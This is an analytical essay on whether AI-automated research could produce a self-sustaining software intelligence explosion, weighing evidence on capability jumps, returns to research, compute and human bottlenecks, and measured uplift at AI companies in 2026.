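About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. That overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers had looked for trends likely to have them. In any given year, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump. When less certain cases are included, features of individual products, such as the size of ships, jumped far more often than other measures. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people care about most, though Grace left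 that question open. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed no substantial jump, but both came before modern language models.

Fifteen trends also had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

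### Emergent abilities

Many abilities of early language models seemed to jump as the models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

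Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will solve 3% of the sums. At 80% per digit it will solve 33%, and at 95% it will solve 77%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large benchmark collection were measured with one of two metrics that gave no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth.

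However, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when answers got partial credit. A wrong sum is also useless no matter how many of its digits are right, so a jump in a pass-or-fail score can be a real jump in usefulness. Still, partial scores can reveal progress that pass-or-fail tests hide.

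### Reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

Two more recent cases are better tests of the missing-piece argument. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored about four points above the trend for earlier models on the ECI, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the old rate. The change in pace mattered more, as Epoch AI found that the best score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. But an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, before the new models came out. Epoch AI also cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

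The second case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the ECI, which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability on a single scale. This version covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its record-setting models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it. Depending on the date, the later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one.

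The range is wide because the later line rests on few models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis by the blog Forecasting AI Futures, found that progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The second comparison depends almost entirely on one release, and the increase would have looked much smaller if Anthropic had announced that model two months later.

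The distance above the old trend line is a more stable measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year, which means the model was about five months ahead of the trend. That is a substantial lead, but a fast takeoff would require years of progress at once.

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a model larger than the Opus models should benefit from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend line, which Mowshowitz took as support in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The result would be equally consistent with some other ingredient that only Mythos Preview had. Forecasting AI Futures also cites an outside guess at the computing used to train Mythos Preview. The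 amount was roughly in line with the industry-wide trend, though it may have been high for Anthropic.

AI-assisted research is a weaker explanation. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had given them no significant help. Its staff did report roughly fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, but that could speed up only the development of later models. Outsiders cannot check the interviews because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, although it shared more of them with external reviewers.

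Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks. Few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score. Epoch AI independently combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, so in that field, at least, the jump was not an artefact of Anthropic's internal tests. Pass-or-fail results could still exaggerate the jump. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps.

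The faster trend did not continue over the next few months. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not surpass Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 described the model's AI research abilities as on the expected trendline. The table compares public ECI scores with the trend that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting reasoning models. It includes Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, but not Mythos Preview, which is missing from Epoch AI's public data.

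| Model | Release in 2026 | Public ECI | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 161.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 |

Fable 5 scored almost five points higher than Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. Anthropic's step up is visible in public scores too, but it moved the company from below the industry trend to roughly on it. No model had scored higher than Fable 5 by 1 September.

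Extending Epoch AI's trend to mid-November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. A model that scored near or above the top of that range would be well ahead of the trend, but one release could not show whether this was another one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

### How much notice a jump would give

A strengthening feedback loop should show up in growth rates before progress becomes dramatic, but a jump caused by finding a missing piece may give no such warning. Progress could look ordinary until a company trained the first system that had the piece, and the company would see the change before anyone else. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it.

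Observers can anticipate some jumps by tracking the right components. They could have anticipated intercontinental missiles, for example, by tracking rocket speeds. But engineers knew how fast a missile had to fly to cross an ocean, while nobody knows what AI lacks or how much of it would be enough for a jump.

Even a modest jump could matter if it made AI much more useful to researchers, because it could strengthen a feedback loop that had been too weak to sustain itself. In the earlier example with elasticities, doubling AI's usefulness raised the strength of the loops from 0.82 to 1.54, past the threshold of 1. A gradual rise would leave time to notice, but finding a missing piece could produce the whole change with one new model.

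## What could stop the feedback loop or hold it back?

Millions of automated researchers would not speed up AI progress for long if good ideas ran out, every test had to wait for scarce chips, or part of the work still needed people. Chan and colleagues think automation could overcome such obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. For a few of them, there is hardly any evidence.

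### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors documented the same pattern in older industries. Chipmaking also had a feedback loop, because better chips run better chip-design software, but the loop never led to runaway progress.

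AI research might differ from other research because better software also provides more researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that ideas in AI will probably get harder to find, but suggests that this may slow progress only slightly once companies can run very large numbers of artificial researchers.

Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in published papers, a proxy for research effort, with the average yearly gain in efficiency. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21,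 entirely above the threshold of 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of the threshold, so they allow either outcome.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not rely on counting papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. Computing made up about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight in estimating research effort. By that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96.

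All these estimates may be too high, because they come from years when the stock of chips was also growing. Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction. If people contribute only a third of research effort, doubling the researchers while the chips stay fixed raises total effort by 26%, and r falls to a third of its estimated value, so 1.9 becomes about 0.6. Of all the figures above, only the top of the language-model interval would still exceed 1. This is the most damaging calculation for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, but it depends heavily on the weight given to computing. If that weight were below 47% instead of two-thirds, an r of 1.9 would still exceed 1 after the correction.

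Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only a model's main training, leaving out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions, and improvements to the software that lets a model use tools. Language model developers have also used ideas from neighbouring fields and from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly than in AI companies. Counting that effort would lower the measured growth in inputs and so raise r.

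The output data are poor too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. It is still plausible that r is 0.5, which would mean the feedback loop slows down, or that it is 2, which would mean the loop accelerates.

### Experiments need chips

A shortage of computing power could hold back the feedback loop, because a company can copy an automated researcher in moments but needs far longer to build a data centre. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They could partly compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models.

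The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, computing eventually limits the pace of progress, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 suggests that researchers and computing are good substitutes for each other.

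Their other calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, probably because they had no good substitute for it. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

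Both answers are based on the same purchases of computing. In one reading, companies bought more computing because it got cheaper. In the other, they bought more even though experiments got more expensive. If the second reading is right, a software intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. If they did, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

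Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The calculation that depends on the number of large experiments therefore uses an assumed number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. An error by a constant factor would not affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both could be distorted.

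It is also unclear how large an experiment has to be. Researchers already use small training runs to predict how larger ones will perform. If a test at a thousandth of full size were a reliable guide, a company could run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that this would raise the limit once but not remove it. To keep raising it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. More efficient algorithms would not help by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-size runs in the same proportion.

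Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt tests on small models. To explain an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, they removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. The improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain, and including published estimates for others kept the total below a hundredfold.

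Comparing models of different sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and data, accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

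If the next big improvement is like the transformer, researchers with a fixed stock of chips may struggle to recognise it, because a method that works best at large scale can look ordinary, or even worse than its rivals, in a small test. But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by commercial standards, and they did not test the newer methods for training models to reason.

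Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies may have found methods that suit ever-larger runs because they were planning such runs. If their stock of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that use their existing chips better, as university researchers already do to some extent. That stock would also be very large by past standards.

### Work that still needs people

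Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days remain, so the project goes ten times faster, and further improvement in the part AI already does cannot speed it up any more. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the AI were only ten times faster than people at its share, the project would take 19 days, a little over five times faster than before. Automating 99% of the work would raise the maximum speedup to a hundred times.

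The law is strict because it assumes that nothing can make up for a shortage of the remaining work. In practice, a team with unlimited coding help might need fewer insights. Tadepalli models research as many tasks that can partly substitute for one another. With the degree of substitution in that model, automating 90% of the tasks gives a ceiling of roughly 370-fold instead of tenfold. The argument about human bottlenecks therefore depends greatly on how well tasks can substitute for one another, which nobody has measured well.

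The share of research tasks that need humans can also keep shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion is still possible if both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) and efficiency (the amount of research a given chip can do on those tasks) improve fast enough. Both are needed because with better efficiency alone, the remaining human tasks hold up the research, and with better capability alone, the same chips are spread over more work.

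Tadepalli estimated the return for capability from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in research, and took the return for efficiency from earlier studies. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so 49% is the chance that AI labour would be enough if computing were no obstacle.

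Tasks that require judgment will probably be the hardest to automate. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to have more trouble choosing research ideas than carrying them out. Two participants thought producing ideas would be easy for AI but telling good ones from bad would be hard. However, Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that in certain settings AI already outperforms experts at predicting which ideas will work.

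In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run, but they fit the idea that AI will find all the improvements it is capable of finding and then stop.

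Such a test may not predict what a more capable system would do. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* warns that experiments in the next year or two will probably involve AI that cannot complete the whole research process. The returns from that AI would diminish even if a later system that could complete the whole process could keep making progress.

### Waiting and working in parallel

Training runs that last months limit how fast the feedback loop can run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers may also wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. In Ord's four-phase picture, growth stops accelerating once the generation time cannot get any shorter.

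If training became four times as efficient, companies could reproduce a three-month run in about three weeks on the same chips. But the resulting model would be no more capable, so they would have to divide each efficiency gain between faster runs and better models. They could also keep improving a model after its main training, although Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

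The growth equation ignores such delays, so it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses the example of a robot factory to show why this is wrong. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator, would let more engineers work at once, but someone would have to develop those tools first.

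Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

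Automated researchers would be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know. Useful teamwork could therefore jump sharply when machines take over research. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies could train their systems to think in more varied ways, and researchers could measure how much this similarity limits progress by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem. There has been very little work on this so far.

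### Data

Language models have learned mainly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that surpass them. In five of the interviews, AI researchers described data as a binding limit, and one participant said it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

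Cunningham and colleagues discuss a stronger claim, that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Filtering poor text out of a training set seems to bring a one-time gain. If much of the past improvement came from such gains, automated researchers would have less left to find than the historical trend suggests.

However, AI can make some of its own data. In mathematics and coding, a model can attempt a problem, have a computer check the answer and learn from the result. Toner and colleagues report that one employee of a leading AI company used internal AI tools to create around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone. Much of AI research can also be tested quickly, whereas biology often requires slow or expensive experiments in the real world. A shortage of data may therefore affect which abilities the loop improves more than whether it continues.

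### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing at all, the other would still use as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Reaching that limit would end one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible speed, AI can at most double its speed.

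A spurt could still be large. If AI could improve processes that used 99% of the computing, efficiency could rise almost a hundredfold before the remaining 1% held it back. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, progress would by then be about six times as fast as at the start.

The loop can also sustain itself while broader abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The broader abilities may depend on data and experience that better algorithms cannot supply. Narrow acceleration would probably extend to software and mathematics, where a computer can check the work, while messier fields moved slowly. AI might solve old mathematical problems while most workplaces changed little.

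The gap between narrow and broad progress might not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while it works. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### Which obstacles could prevent an explosion?

Each obstacle could prevent a software intelligence explosion under some conditions and merely slow or shorten it under others.

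| Obstacle | Would prevent an explosion if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | r is below 1 when chips are fixed | Slows the acceleration, and ends it when ideas run low |
| Computing for experiments | Large experiments are essential and nothing can replace them | Lowers r, perhaps below 1 |
| Tasks that need people | The human share stops shrinking, or shrinks too slowly | Delays it |
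| Long training runs | Runs stay long and each brings only a modest gain | Delays it, and eventually stops the acceleration |
| Limits on parallel work | Teams cannot grow usefully fast enough | Delays it |
| Data | AI research itself runs short of useful feedback | Confines it to some abilities |
| Low ceilings | Little improvement remains | Shortens it to a spurt |

Limited computing power for experiments and diminishing returns to research are the barriers most likely to prevent an explosion, because more or smarter researchers might not be enough to overcome them. The two are closely linked, since adjusting for a fixed supply of chips pushes most estimates of r below 1. Long training runs are a weaker barrier, because a few generations of models with large gains could still fit years of progress into months.

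Even without self-sustaining acceleration, automation could bring a large one-off jump in the speed of AI progress. The stock of chips will also grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments are the bottleneck, that growth would keep progress moving, but at a pace set by factories and power supplies.

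## How close is AI development to the threshold now?

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and outside evaluators had judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Neither fact shows that AI has crossed the threshold of self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, according to the most direct calculation of the distance to the threshold, but that calculation depends on numbers that the companies mostly do not disclose.

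### What the companies measure

Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company also estimates how much of its research and development work AI completes on its own, with people supervising only at a high level. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The second measure is more informative because it covers whole pieces of work, and by that measure people still do most of the work. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, Anthropic's staff would get through about 35% more work.

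Other Anthropic figures come from tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Code that engineers have tuned for years probably leaves much less room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research judgment in which Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

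OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code. The results also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The 46% figure overstates what agents could do across the whole job if researchers hold back work they expect an agent to botch, and the rise from 23% understates the improvement if they hand over harder tasks as the agents get better.

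Google DeepMind found no significant change in the overall speed of its AI development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

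A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International reported in November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but both statements could be true. AI might now supply much of the research effort while progress stays at its old speed, because new ideas are getting harder to find.

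### Code, uplift and speed

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output, and uplift differs from the speed of AI progress. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of that work. The researcher saves 24% of their time and can do about 1.3 times as much as before. If people supply a third of research effort and computing supplies the rest, total research effort rises by only about 10%. Progress would speed up by roughly that much at first, and by less as ideas got harder to find. Progress can also speed up without any uplift if a company buys more chips.

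Counting output does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. The total includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

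### How much uplift do researchers get?

Most published estimates of uplift are self-reported. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026. Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median uplift of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. In a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's first study of time horizons, said he suspected that those numbers were inflated.

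In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives one straightforward reading of a fourfold uplift, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. The speed-up would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI is that useful. The employees may have been answering a narrower question, such as how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI. Those tend to be the tasks AI does best, and employees might not have done some of them without it.

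METR (2026) found other faults in an earlier Anthropic survey about Opus 4.6. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge their productivity with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025, cited in Cunningham and colleagues) found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. The AI tools in that study are long out of date, but people still have difficulty judging their own speed.

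### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the distance to the threshold to one question: how much does research effort grow when AI gains one more point on the ECI? In their model, acceleration sustains itself if this product exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

The return to research is r, estimated here as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. For the effect of efficiency on the ECI they use 6.5, based on how scores have risen with training compute. The unit here is a natural logarithm, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The missing number is the gain per point, and the product reaches 1 when that gain is

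1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points roughly double research effort, and the doubled effort is just enough to stop progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the gain per point directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a generous estimate by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model with its first coding agent in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If uplift grew from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%. For the gain to average 15% per point, uplift would have had to reach almost twelvefold.

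The true figure could easily be lower than 9% per point. If the uplift were 1.4 to 2 times, the range in METR's survey, the gain would be only 2% to 4% per point. The fourfold uplift also came from Mythos Preview, which Opus 4.8 did not surpass. If Mythos Preview would have scored four points higher than Opus 4.8, the 9% would fall to about 7%. Finally, the calculation treats a gain for employees as a gain in all research effort. If people supplied only a third of that effort, the 9% would fall to 3%.

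But an average over fifteen months can also hide a recent increase. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How far the threshold could move

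The 15% threshold depends on the return to research, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues' worked example uses a return of about 1.4, which lowers the threshold to 11%. The table also shows the effect of changing either growth rate.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Return in Chan and colleagues' example | 1.4 | 11% |
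| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, effort threefold | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency grows threefold a year, effort fivefold | 0.7 | 23% |

One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which counts improvements at every stage of training, puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. That would place the generous 9% above the threshold, but it fits poorly with the best public ECI score, which rose by only about 14 points a year. Tenfold efficiency growth should add about 15 points a year, and growth in training compute of four to five times a year should add another 9 or 10, for a total of about 24 or 25. With threefold efficiency growth and the same growth in compute, the expected total is 16 to 18 points, which is much closer.

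Research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that this kind of spending was still small. If it is no longer small, and efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the return on research effort is lower and the threshold is higher.

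The 11% figure also mixes two definitions of research effort. The return of 1.4 rests on estimates that count only research labour, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers together. A return on labour should be paired with the uplift to labour, which gives 1.4 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.8. Using the return on all research effort and the gain in all research effort gives 1 × 0.03 × 6.5, or about 0.2. The first result is probably too high, because it credits researchers with progress that came from extra chips. Both results are below 1, and both assume that the fourfold uplift was real.

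### Progress on public scales

If the loop were getting much stronger, capability scores should by now be rising faster. The public ECI showed little sign of this over the summer, when no model beat Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5 for almost three months, but scores rose faster in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by 23 October and was still behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

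Extrapolating the earlier trend gave about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range up to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, so the rise was not confined to one company. Measured from Fable 5 in June, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. But that rate is based on two releases, and the same calculation in August would have shown no progress since June.

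Time horizons have lengthened as well, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. To measure a horizon of several weeks, an evaluator needs tasks that take people at least that long, and an estimate of how long each one takes. In August, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment of AI research automation because, as Benzinga (2026) reported, its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further improvement.

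Revenue is a rougher external indicator. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration occurs because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, makes up a rising share of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold. Combined growth would therefore speed up even if neither company grew faster.

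### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about research speed inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, as well as data on training compute and staffing, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

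METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Research often involves vaguer problems, where progress may be slower. AP (2026) summarized the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.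 Forecasting AI Futures had earlier raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks and so inflates its scores.

A rival explanation is that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the underlying pace did not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump also fits the data well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a substantial acceleration, though smaller than METR's headline figure.

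METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

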